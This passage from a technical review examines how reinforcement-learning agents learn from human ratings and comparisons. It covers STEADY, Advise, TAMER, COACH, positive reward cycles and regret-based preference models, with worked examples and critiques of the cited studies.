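Yu and colleagues argue that the scores are useful once an algorithm adjusts for each person's habits. Their filter, called STEADY, works on one person's scores at a time:

1. Split the first 20 scores at their average. Those above it go into a good pile and the rest into a bad pile.
2. Try each new score in both piles, and keep it in whichever leaves the piles further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how many points the scores in one pile would have to move, on average, to turn it into the other.
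3. Give the score a weight. It starts at 1, goes up for a score on the far side of its pile's average, away from the other pile, and usually goes down for a score on the near side.
4. If the score lies within three standard deviations of both piles' averages, exchange the lowest good score for the highest bad one, to pull the piles apart. The exchange doesn't apply if the new score is itself one of these extremes.
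5. Pass the weight to the learning algorithm, with a plus sign for good and a minus sign for bad.

Take a generous worker whose good scores centre on 9 and whose bad scores centre on 6, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-shaped spread. The weight formula adds up shares of the pile. For a score of 5, it adds the share of the bad pile lying between the two averages (0.50) and the share between 5 and the pile's own average (0.34), so the robot receives −1.84. A 7 also belongs with the bad scores but sits on the near side, and becomes −0.84. If the designer had simply subtracted 5 from every score, the robot would have received 0 and +2, and would have taken this worker's mild criticism for praise. (Taken literally, the published formula makes the near-side weight grow as a score approaches the other pile, where one would expect it to shrink.)

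To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's ratings and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. They measured success with the hand-written reward, which could range from −50 to 14 per run. Agents trained on STEADY's output averaged 4.22 more reward than agents trained on good/bad ratings, and 5.12 more than those trained on raw scores with 5 subtracted. They also did better than agents trained with two simpler ways of converting scores into good and bad, one splitting at 5 and the other at the average of the last 20 scores.

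The scores helped only after filtering, and without it they did slightly worse than good/bad ratings. The good/bad ratings were not filtered, and the scores used for the test came from the same study that had prompted the design. STEADY always divides scores into good and bad, so even if every move were good, it would still label the lower scores as bad. It also can't detect a worker who consistently prefers the wrong move.

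### Counting approvals

Another approach dispenses with the size of the rating and treats each answer as a vote on whether the action was right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, proposed a rule of this kind called Advise. It has one parameter for the teacher, C, the probability that a "right" or "wrong" label agrees with the optimal policy. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a given state, the probability that the action is optimal is

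C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.86 and three net approvals, this is 0.636 / (0.636 + 0.003), or 99.6%. One net approval gives 86%. At C = 0.7, three net approvals give only 93%, and at C = 0.5 the labels carry no information. A negative Δ works the same way in reverse.

The formula starts each action at even odds. Griffith and colleagues used a version in which only one action per state can be optimal, so approving one action also counts against the others. If the arm has five possible moves and only "left" has received labels, three net approvals make it 98.3% likely to be the right one. The agent then multiplies these probabilities by its own estimates from trial and error. If there are just two moves, three net approvals for "left" give it a 99.6% probability, against 0.4% for "right". If the agent's own estimates are 70% for "right" and 30% for "left", the combined estimate is 99%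 for "left".

The slip estimate measures how often a worker's ratings agree with the worker's own opinion, whereas C measures how often they agree with the optimal policy. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that noise corrupts the message on its way to the agent, which makes the two equal. Taking C = 0.86 from the slip estimate relies on that assumption. If the worker's settled opinion is right for only 80% of moves, three approvals from that worker for the same move should leave the agent about 80% sure, even if the formula gives a probability much closer to 1.

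Advise also uses only the difference between approvals and disapprovals, so it gives the same answer for 3 approvals and 0 disapprovals as for 53 and 50. The second record is a reason to doubt that the teacher is right 86% of the time, but Advise can't revise that figure because C, the teacher's assumed accuracy, is fixed in advance. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) criticises the rule for requiring C to be known beforehand. It extends Advise to estimate a separate C for each trainer as the labels come in, but tests the extension only on simulated trainers.

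Griffith and colleagues also used simulated teachers, in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the labels were right only 55% of the time, Advise learned about as fast as an agent with no teacher. In Pac-Man, three rival methods that converted the labels into rewards did worse than the agent with no teacher. Advise was given the correct value of C, the probability that a label is right, which no designer knows for a real person. In another test, where the labels were right 80% of the time, setting C to 0.55 removed most of the benefit.

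### Advise with human teachers

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested the rule with feedback from 26 volunteers in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes, practised giving feedback, and then judged recorded games by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every move, so people had time to answer. The researchers set C to 0.7 for everyone. They then gave the labels to agents that were also learning by trial and error, and averaged each agent's score over 1,000 games.

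| Source of labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The people taught better than the simulated teacher, which Cederborg and colleagues hadn't expected. The researchers counted 780 learning runs as separate samples when calculating their margins of error, although only 26 people supplied the labels. With a sample size of 26, the margins would be about 6 points on the first board and 22 on the second, still smaller than the people's lead on each board.

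The simulated teacher used one policy that always won and marked any departure from it as bad. Several other routes also won, and people approved of them. Scoring the volunteers against that one policy would have counted many of their best answers as errors. This is a serious problem for measuring C in people, because the result depends on whether the reference includes all the good actions. The experiment didn't measure C. The labels were useful to an algorithm that assumed they were 70% accurate, but people's actual accuracy could have been higher or somewhat lower.

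Cederborg and colleagues add in a footnote that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again, although the rule treats each answer as independent.

The volunteers gave no feedback on roughly 30% of the moves. Counting silence as approval improved learning, even when the researchers had told people that Pac-Man would take silence as a sign that it could have done better. But the recorded games were much better than random play, so approving of every move in them also worked better than disapproving of every move. The result may therefore be due more to the quality of those recordings than to what people mean by silence.

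### Letting people choose their own scale

A designer could let people make up their own rating scale, since they use a fixed one so differently. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) did this in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* with eight participants, most of whom worked in computing. The participants rated clips of two simulated robots, an arm reaching for a target and a one-legged hopper. They could replay a clip, skip it, or add a new lowest grade if it was worse than the clips before it. They ended up with between 4 and 12 grades, some of which held only one clip.

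People often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar totals under the programmed reward. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences the reward misses. That may be right, especially as the instructions told participants to favour slow, controlled movements and to give credit for staying near the target. But random mistakes would also make the ratings of similar clips vary. Telling the two apart would require showing the clips again, as Yu and colleagues did, because differences that reflect a preference would mostly reappear in the second set of ratings.

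The learning method, R4, uses only the order of each person's grades. It takes one clip from every grade, ranks these clips by the reward the model currently predicts, and penalises the mean squared difference between the clips' ranks and their grades. If the grades are 1, 2 and 0 but the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, and training adjusts the predicted rewards to reduce it. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each participant, so a 6 from a strict person doesn't have to mean the same thing as a 6 from a lenient one.

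With the human ratings, hoppers trained through R4 earned an average of 1,410, against 724 for an earlier method that assigns each grade a fixed band of reward. R4 also did better on the reaching task. Kharyal and colleagues prove that random errors in the ratings need not change how behaviours are ranked, as long as better behaviour still gets higher ratings on average. Someone who consistently rates fast, wild reaching above careful reaching would violate that condition.

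They also simulated noise by moving a share of the ratings up or down by one grade. On a pendulum-balancing task, R4 with 80% of its ratings altered did about as well as the earlier method with 10% altered. Real raters may make larger errors than these. With one-grade errors, two ratings of the same clip can differ by at most two grades, but on Yu and colleagues' eleven-point scale, 22% of the repeated scores differed by three points or more.

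## Ratings that depend on the learner

When a robot learns during the session, its changing performance gives people a reason to change their ratings, which is absent when they rate fixed recordings. A hesitant move towards the button might earn praise if the arm was flailing a minute ago, but criticism if it usually goes straight there.

Many algorithms cannot represent ratings that depend on the learner. They assume that a rating is a number H(s, a), which depends only on the state s and the action a. Under this assumption, a person would always give the same rating to the same action in the same state, regardless of which learner took it or how that learner had behaved before.

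Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER around this function. Whenever the person gives a rating, TAMER compares it with the rating it predicted and adjusts its predictions. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered a move's long-term effects before rating it. But they suspected that H was "a moving target", since trainers would probably expect more of a better agent. They hadn't tested this, but they chose learning methods that can follow gradual changes.

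Other designers treat ratings as ordinary rewards, which the agent tries to accumulate over time. This also requires people to give ratings that add up to the highest total for the right behaviour.

### Rewards in a kitchen game

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot could turn, pick things up, put them down and use them on one another, and the kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Participants could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse. They could also click on an object to mark a reward as being about it, but the learning algorithm did not use these marks. All but one participant taught the task successfully. A software fault cut some sessions short, and part of the analysis covers only 13 people.

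Although the instructions described the rewards as feedback, 15 of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Leaving an empty bowl on the shelf isn't part of baking a cake, so Thomaz and colleagues interpret these rewards as guidance about what to pick up next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had last used.

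This model mismatch can teach the robot the wrong thing. Suppose the robot has just put the flour back on the shelf, and the person rewards the bowl to suggest picking it up. The algorithm credits the reward to putting back the flour. Many participants adjusted their teaching to the learner by giving up object rewards after noticing that they made no difference.

On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, before the robot was behaving correctly, so its improvement doesn't fully explain the bias. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped punishing the robot because it didn't visibly react. Someone who is generous to every learner would show the same bias, so the percentage alone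 is weak evidence against a fixed H.

### More feedback or less as training goes on

In a study by Thomaz and colleagues, the number of rewards people gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to get used to the game and give less feedback. For many people the rate approached or passed one reward per action, and the average over whole sessions was 0.77. The robot's progress was hard to see until it started the task again after a failure, and participants said they gave more rewards once they realised that their feedback was helping.

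MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite three studies in which feedback instead tapered off, and point out that trainers may give less feedback because the learner has improved or because they are tired. The kitchen result doesn't necessarily conflict with these studies, because people might give more feedback while they are finding out that it works and less once the learner behaves well. The reported rise leaves out the last quarter of training, when such a decline would be most likely.

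One of the three studies, *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), tried to change how often people gave feedback. Students trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and in one version the agent responded to a drop in feedback by choosing moves it predicted would be worse. This increased the total feedback people gave, but its effect on the agent's eventual play was unclear. Tiredness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for tapering, since people could still give more feedback when the agent made worse moves.

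But how often people give feedback can't show whether H is fixed. An agent that plays badly makes different moves, and people may always comment more on bad moves than on good ones. A proper test has to keep the state and action the same and change only what the learner did earlier.

### The same step after a different past

MacGlashan and colleagues ran such a test by asking online workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider that ranged from an electric shock (−50) to praise and treats (50), with doing nothing at 0.

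Each worker saw three attempts. In the first two, depending on the worker's group, the dog was bad (it walked straight through the green), alright (it avoided the green but took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third, the dog took the detour in all three groups. The researchers compared the groups' ratings of the first step of that attempt, which was identical for everyone.

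| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

A single function H(s, a) can't produce both praise and criticism for the same step. The group that had seen a bad dog differed significantly from each of the other groups, but the difference between the alright and good groups could easily be due to chance.

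About half of the people who had seen a bad dog rated the step 24 or higher, but the group's mean was 9.8, so the rest must have averaged below zero. Some of them may have been judging the detour by a fixed standard. The researchers also told everyone at the start whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so part of the effect may come from that label.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a rating resembles the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour. If so, the baseline for ratings changes as the learner improves.

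In this example, a state has three actions with values 0, 5 and 10. The learner already acts perfectly in every other state, so these values stay fixed. A teacher who reports the exact advantage would give the following ratings.

| What the learner nearly always does here | Rating of the worst action | Rating of the middle action | Rating of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst action (0) | 0 | +5 | +10 |
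| The middle action (5) | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| The best action (10) | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action is rated +5 while the learner performs badly and −5 once it performs well. Praise for the best action shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, so the teacher can gradually stop giving feedback. The size of a rating also shows how much a change matters.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), is designed for ratings like these. It belongs to a family called actor-critic algorithms, in which one component chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. COACH puts the person in the critic's place. If π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and f is the rating, COACH changes the parameters θ of the policy by

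Δθ = k f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here k is a small step size and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that increases the action's probability fastest. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative rating makes it less likely, and a zero leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) makes the changes larger for rare actions, to compensate for the person having fewer chances to rate them.

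MacGlashan and colleagues show that this rule leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the average rating satisfies

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s).

Q is the action's value under the learner's current policy, and v can be any quantity that doesn't depend on the action. The probabilities of all the actions add up to one, so giving every action the same extra rating can't raise them all. The effects of the extra rating cancel over many tries, and v drops out. A teacher can therefore report action values or advantages, or be equally strict about every action in a state. Random errors that average zero are also harmless in the long run. Systematic errors that favour one action over another are not harmless, and neither is a habit of giving the same "good" rating to small and large improvements.

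To report these values exactly, the teacher would also have to see the learner's policy directly, but a person can only estimate it from what the learner does.

### What TAMER does with fading praise

TAMER doesn't add up ratings, but fading praise can still lead it to choose a worse action. In the three-action example, suppose praise for the best action has faded from 10 to 2, and the middle action last earned a 5, when the learner was doing badly. A TAMER agent whose predictions match the latest ratings predicts 5 for the middle action and 2 for the best one, so it goes back to the middle action. COACH responds to the 2 by making the best action more likely.

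MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it could see a ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first used a rapid burst of rewards to train TAMER to stay for the ball, then trained it to drive forward for the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot stayed, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for staying, it drove forward. That reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted rating for staying below the one for moving.

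COACH learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several skills. The trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately gave less praise over time and used other techniques that COACH supports, so the demonstration doesn't show how well COACH would work with ordinary users. TAMER was also at a disadvantage on one of the combined tasks because it couldn't credit a reward to a long sequence of earlier actions.

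### Where people's ratings depart from the advantage

The virtual dog experiment supports the advantage account only in part. The account correctly predicts praise for the detour after bad behaviour and criticism after good behaviour. But when a dog that has taken the detour twice takes it again, it is doing what it usually does, so the advantage is about zero and the rating should be too. People gave that step an average of −18.3, significantly below zero. The account also predicts the harshest ratings after good behaviour, but the average rating was harsher after repeated detours, though the difference was not significant.

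People may have been annoyed that the dog was repeating a mistake they had already rated twice. Or they may have judged it partly by the instructions, which asked for the fastest route. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict criticism for the repeated detour.

The −18.3 doesn't necessarily invalidate COACH's guarantee. If people would have rated every possible first step about 18 points too low, the extra strictness would cancel out. Checking this would require ratings of the other steps from the same starting point. Even if the ratings were equally low, the strictness would cancel out only over many tries of every action, and a real training session may be too short for that.

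### How an agent can live on praise

Treating ratings as rewards leads to a different problem. Suppose a dog is one step from its house. Going in earns a reward of 1 and ends the lesson. Stepping back earns a scolding of −0.5, and returning earns praise of 1. With rewards multiplied by 0.9 for every step of delay, the value V of stepping back and forth forever satisfies

V = −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81V,

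which gives V ≈ 2.1. A dog that maximises rewards will therefore never go in. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle, a loop that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain. The owner could break it by making the scolding as strong as the praise, which brings V down to about −0.5, or by rewarding the dog only for entering the house.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people avoid such loops. On a three-by-three grid, a dog had to walk up two squares and then right two squares to reach its house without stepping on four garden squares. Each of 39 people rated 24 single moves, supposedly made by 24 different dogs, on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (treats).

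Ratings from 36 of the 39 people contained at least one positive reward cycle. For loops through the garden, the researchers used each person's answers about which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would accept. The ratings for one six-step loop, out along the path and back through the garden, added up to +1.20 on average. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found only one person whose ratings followed the pattern that a reward-maximising learner needs.

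The loops appeared whether the scale used physical rewards and punishments or only praise and scolding. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new people, 40 for each scale, and found the loops in the ratings of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

In the original group, 15 people mostly praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house. Such ratings would be a problem for TAMER too, since a step toward the house and a step away from it can get the same rating.

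### Do people notice when an agent exploits them?

People didn't see what those 24 dogs did before or after the action they rated, so they might rate differently after watching an agent walk in circles. Ho and colleagues tested this with 540 people, split over three versions of the task. Two versions showed a dog, and the third showed a child who had to keep off a white carpet. Each person taught one of six learning algorithms for ten simulated days. Four of the algorithms maximised the ratings they received, and the other two used the ratings as evidence about which actions the teacher considered correct.

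People taught all six algorithms to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the complete route to the two that treated ratings as evidence. Algorithms that maximised rewards tended to collect praise along the path without finishing the route, and people did not reduce their praise for these steps any faster to stop them. In one version, people gave slightly more praise to the reward-maximising algorithms that planned ahead, which are better at finding loops. In general, the better an algorithm was at maximising rewards, the less successfully people taught it the task.

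All six algorithms learned the task from simulated teachers that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished wrong turns, so the task itself wasn't too hard for them. People seem to have been teaching in a way that suited a different kind of learner.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use ratings to communicate which actions are right. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how this differs from giving rewards, using the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student may keep writing them long after the mentor has stopped reading, but would have no reason to if praise were the only goal.

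### Praise that shrinks but doesn't disappear

In Ho and colleagues' formal model, a rating depends on whether the action matches the behaviour the teacher wants, so a correct step should earn the same praise every day. Communication alone therefore doesn't explain why the learner's past affects ratings. To see how ratings change over time, the researchers showed people a single dog programmed in advance to improve.

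The 37 people in the first version of this experiment gave less praise for correct steps as the days went by. After two days of perfect behaviour, they still rated these steps at about 0.65. A second version, with 41 people, continued for seven perfect days, after which the average rating was still about 0.43. By then, the ratings on the six-step loop added up to 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Fading praise had removed most of the net reward from that loop, although other loops may still have produced one.

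These ratings probably combine a fixed standard with a comparison to the learner's past. Under a fixed H, they would not have declined, and under a pure advantage, a correct step should have earned zero once the dog always got it right, yet people went on praising it. MacGlashan and colleagues' repeated detour points to a similar mixture, because people criticised a dog that kept making the same mistake. Its −18.3 would be about −0.37 on Ho and colleagues' scale. Boredom could also account for some of the decline, because the slider started at zero for every move and a bored person might not drag it as far.

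The experiment also gives some evidence on whether people can estimate a learner's policy, as COACH needs them to. At the end of each day, participants in the first version judged how good the dog was and how much it had improved. Their judgements of ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the dog chose correctly, but the correlation for improvement was only 0.44. The dog had only a handful of possible moves, so the high correlation for ability is weak evidence that people could judge a robot with many joints and a policy that changes several times a minute.

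### Robot errors change the kind of feedback

A robot's performance can affect both the kind of feedback people choose and what they say. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed people six recordings of a robot arm preparing a salad. Two were successful. In the others, the arm failed to grip a cup of tomatoes, spilled onion outside the bowl, poured from an empty cup or added dishwasher pods. For each recording, 32 people chose between clicking "good" or "bad" and naming a movement the robot should make, such as "move to left". Another 30 wrote comments in their own words. Everyone also marked the part of the recording their feedback was about.

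People who could choose how to give feedback were more likely to click good or bad when the robot succeeded and to name a movement when it failed. They also marked shorter stretches of the failed attempts and spent more time on them. The effects were weaker among people who wrote comments. They wrote more about failures, but there was only modest evidence that they marked shorter stretches (p = 0.043) and no evidence that they took longer (p = 0.67).

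This pattern could mislead an algorithm that learns only from good/bad clicks. If people express much of their criticism by naming movements, the remaining clicks will make the robot look better than it is. The worst error, the one with the dishwasher pods, was a partial exception, since people clicked good or bad more often for it than for the other failures. One participant explained that the robot seemed to lack a concept, which was hard to teach through a series of movements.

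Some of the written comments were encouraging even when the robot had failed. One person responded to the missed tomatoes with "you'll get it next time". Software that scored this comment by its friendly tone would count the failure as a success.

The robot in the recordings never learned, so Huang and colleagues tested how feedback depends on the behaviour people have just seen. They did not test whether the same behaviour gets different feedback when the robot has behaved differently in the past. Using recordings may have less effect on how often people give feedback. Knox and colleagues told 27 people they were teaching a Tetris agent and 30 others they were only critiquing a recording, and the two groups gave feedback at similar rates.

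### Shifting standards in live training

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) checked whether people's standards changed in ratings that 50 people had given while agents learned three games: bowling, finding treasure, and hide and seek. They suspected that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to go straight for the goal. They plotted short stretches of play so that similar ones appeared close together, and coloured each by its rating. Neighbouring points often had very different ratings, especially in the treasure and hide-and-seek games.

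Ji and Chen take this as support for their hypothesis, but the plots don't show whether the ratings changed in a consistent direction over time. Random slips or delayed reactions would also scatter the colours, as would a similarity measure that misses something people care about, such as whether the agent is moving towards the treasure or away from it.

Their remedy is to compare only ratings given close together. Each group of ten consecutive ratings covers about five seconds and produces 45 pairs. They treat the higher-rated behaviour in each pair as the one the person preferred, and count differences smaller than 5% of the scale as ties. In the three-action example, the middle action is rated +5 when the learner is bad, against 0 for the worst action, and −5 when the learner is good, against 0 for the best. Both comparisons give the right order, whereas averaging the middle action's two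 ratings would give 0, the same as the other two actions.

Agents trained on these comparisons did better than agents trained on the raw ratings when the feedback was good. Combining the models of many people made the method more reliable. The improvement is consistent with shifting standards, but turning ten ratings into 45 pairs also gives the algorithm more to learn from, and the rule for ties removes some small random differences. A more direct test would show people early clips again late in training and compare those whose agent had improved with those whose agent had not. If standards rise as the agent improves, only the first group should rate the old clips more strictly.

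## What people judge when they compare two behaviours

When people pick the better of two clips, they don't use a rating scale, so it doesn't matter whether one labeller is stricter than another. They still have to judge the clips by some criterion, and most algorithms assume it is the total reward collected in each clip. That assumption fits some sets of human answers worse than assuming people chose at random.

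### Labels that contradict the reward more often than not

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, checked two sets of human comparisons against a hand-written reward. Each comparison was between two clips of a simulated robot hand turning a pen to a target position. The hand was controlled by people in the first set, pen-human, and by a program trained to imitate people in the second, pen-cloned. The human labels contradicted the reward in 60% of the pen-human comparisons and 55% of the pen-cloned ones. Yang and colleagues describe the labels as exceptionally noisy.

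Independent slips can't produce such a rate, except by luck. If a labeller means to pick the clip with more reward but hits the wrong key with probability e, the expected share of contradictions is e, which reaches 50% only when the labeller is answering at random. If the labeller follows another criterion, and it disagrees with the reward on a share d of the pairs, the expected share is

d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e.

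Slips pull this figure towards 50% but never move it past 50%. If e is 14%, the rough slip rate implied by Yu and colleagues' repeated good/bad ratings, the labeller's criterion would have to disagree with the reward on about 64% of the pairs to produce 60% contradictions.

The sets are small, with 100 pairs of clips each, according to *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), which trained agents on the same labels. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would contradict the reward at least 55 times in 100 about 18% of the time, and at least 60 times about 3% of the time. Luck could therefore explain why the observed rates differ from 50%. But if the labellers were mostly following the reward, a 14% slip rate would produce only about 14 contradictions per set, so luck can't explain rates near 50%.

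The labels come from the collection released with *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023). The researchers did the labelling themselves because they considered answers from online workers too noisy. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which also uses the collection, describes the labellers as domain experts with specific criteria to apply. *Preference Transformer* gives the criteria for its walking robots and robot arms, but it doesn't cover the pen task.

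Ties are another possible cause. Kim and colleagues let labellers give a neutral answer when they couldn't decide. The pen task also has a sparse reward, so two clips may well earn the same total. Yang and colleagues define their figure as the share of preferences that contradict the reward, but don't explain how they treated ties. Suppose 40 of the 100 pairs had equal totals, and every choice between them counted as a contradiction. The labeller would then only have to disagree with the reward on 30% of the other 60 pairs to reach 58%.

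A fault in the data could also explain the result. Kim and colleagues use 1 to mean that the second clip is better and 0 to mean that the first is, whereas Yang and colleagues use 1 to mean that the first clip is better and 0 to mean a tie. There is no sign that anyone confused the two notations, but swapping the clips would turn a true rate of 40% into 60%. Haste may also have affected the labels. Kim and colleagues report that labelling took at most ten minutes for most of their sets, including robot-arm sets of 500 pairs. That is at most 1.2 seconds per pair, although each clip lasts three seconds, so either the labellers judged many pairs at a glance or the reported time is wrong.

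The remaining explanation is that the labellers were judging something other than the reward. A clip that starts with the pen already in position can collect reward from the first frame. A clip in which the hand turns the pen through a difficult angle and reaches the position only at the end collects much less, but a labeller judging skill may prefer it. If the set contains many such pairs, a careful and consistent labeller will contradict the reward most of the time. The clips and labels are public, so a recount could help test this explanation by leaving out pairs with equal reward totals and checking the most obvious cases for reversed labels.

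### What the noise test can establish

To test the effect of noisy labels, Yang and colleagues had a program compare clips of a four-legged robot by their true reward, then altered a growing share of its answers at random. With 20% altered, their method still did better than every rival method they tested. As the share approached 50%, all the methods got worse and the gap between them shrank. They conclude that the quality of the human labels is what mainly limits their method's performance on the pen task.

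The test shows what happens when errors are random. If a program flips half of all labels at random, the labels carry no information, so any method that depends on them has to fail. A person who contradicts the reward 60% of the time because of a different criterion still provides plenty of information, though about a different goal. Measuring both cases as a "noise ratio" hides the distinction. (The paper also describes the corruption in two ways. In one, every altered preference is reversed, and in the other, some become ties, which do less damage.)

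We can't tell from the agents' scores on the pen task how useful the labels were. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on pen-human and 89 on pen-cloned, and one of its rivals scored about 76 and 75. These scores are surprisingly good, given that the labels mostly contradict the reward used to score the agents, but an agent could do quite well by imitating the recordings and learning little from the labels. The recordings come from people doing the task or from a program imitating them, and for this task Yang and colleagues added a term that rewards copying the recorded actions.

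### When people overrule the score

Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that labels can contradict a reward and still teach the task. They compared their own labels with those of a scripted teacher, a program that always picks the clip with the higher total reward. The two disagreed often on every task. In one pair of clips of a four-legged robot in a maze, the program preferred the clip in which the robot ended up closer to the goal but on its back, while the person preferred the one in which it was still on its feet. The person's choice was required, because labellers had been instructed to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer to the goal.

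The researchers then trained agents on both sets of labels and scored the agents with the hand-written reward. The standard approach assumes people add up the rewards of all moments with equal weight. *Preference Transformer* instead learns a weight for each moment and lets a moment's reward depend on what came before it, so a fall can outweigh a second of ordinary walking.

| Average score on the walking and hopping tasks | Scripted labels | Human labels |
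|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for every moment | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| Learned weights and context | 80.1 | 83.7 |

An agent trained directly on the hand-written reward averaged 84.4. So human labels that often disagreed with the reward produced agents that scored about as well on it, provided the algorithm could represent what the labellers were reacting to. The equal-weights method scored 17 points lower with human labels than with scripted ones. Most of that drop comes from one hopping task with highly variable results (an average of 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3 over eight runs), so its size is uncertain. The labellers had also invented the method and knew the tasks far better than an ordinary user would.

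In the *Residual Reward Models* study, five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The interface displayed each clip's total reward above the animation as a guide for close calls, and the instructions asked people to avoid ties. In some pairs, most of the volunteers chose the clip with the lower reward, even though seeing the numbers should have pulled them towards the higher one. According to the paper, a behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect to someone watching it.

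The paper gives an example of such a pair but doesn't count them, so it has no contradiction rate to compare with the 60%. The clumsiness is also the researchers' explanation, and they report no interviews with the volunteers. Still, independent slips are unlikely to explain why several people agreed. If five people each had a 14% chance of hitting the wrong key, three or more of them would make the same mistake on a given pair about 2% of the time.

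### Three accounts of a comparison

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the idea that people just add up the reward. These keep the noisily rational choice rule and change only the score g that a person gives each clip.

| Account | Score of a clip, g | What the person is judging |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | How much reward the clip collected |
| Regret | Σ A\*(sₜ, aₜ) | How close each move came to the best possible one |
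| Belief-based | Σ Aᵇ(sₜ, aₜ) | How good each move was for an agent with the abilities the person expects |

A\* is the advantage of a move when the agent acts perfectly afterwards. It is zero for the best move and negative for any other, so its sum over a clip is the negative of the clip's regret. Aᵇ is the advantage under the policy b that the person believes the agent will follow.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret account. When actions have predictable results and there is no discount for delay, the sum simplifies to

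regret = V\*(start) − [Σ r + V\*(end)],

where V\* is the total reward a perfect agent would still collect from a given position. The summed-reward account uses only the middle term and ignores where the clip begins and ends.

Suppose every move of the button-pressing arm has a reward of −1, and two clips both begin with the arm four moves from the button. In clip A, the arm makes two moves towards the button. In clip B, it makes two moves away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward account predicts an even split. Clip A ends two moves from the button, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. Clip B ends six moves away, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. At β = 1, the regret account predicts that 98% of people will choose clip A.

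Judging by regret differs from preferring whichever clip ends nearer the goal. In a third clip, the arm starts ten moves away from the button and makes two good moves, ending eight moves away. Its regret is zero, so the regret account predicts an even split between this clip and clip A. Someone who judges by the final frame would pick clip A, because it ends much closer to the button.

The accounts also treat luck differently. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, which makes it the better choice. Someone who judges by summed reward will prefer a winning gamble to the safe action and the safe action to a losing gamble. They would answer the same way if the prize were only 9, even though the gamble would then be the worse choice. Someone who judges by regret would prefer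 the gamble when the prize is 11, even after seeing it lose, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even after seeing the gamble win. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the interface.

The regret and summed-reward accounts make the same prediction in the common case where two clips start in the same place, both run to the end of the task and involve no chance, because the start and end values cancel. An experimenter who shows only such clips therefore can't learn which account is right. The predictions differ for short excerpts, which most of the studies in this section used.

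### A delivery game

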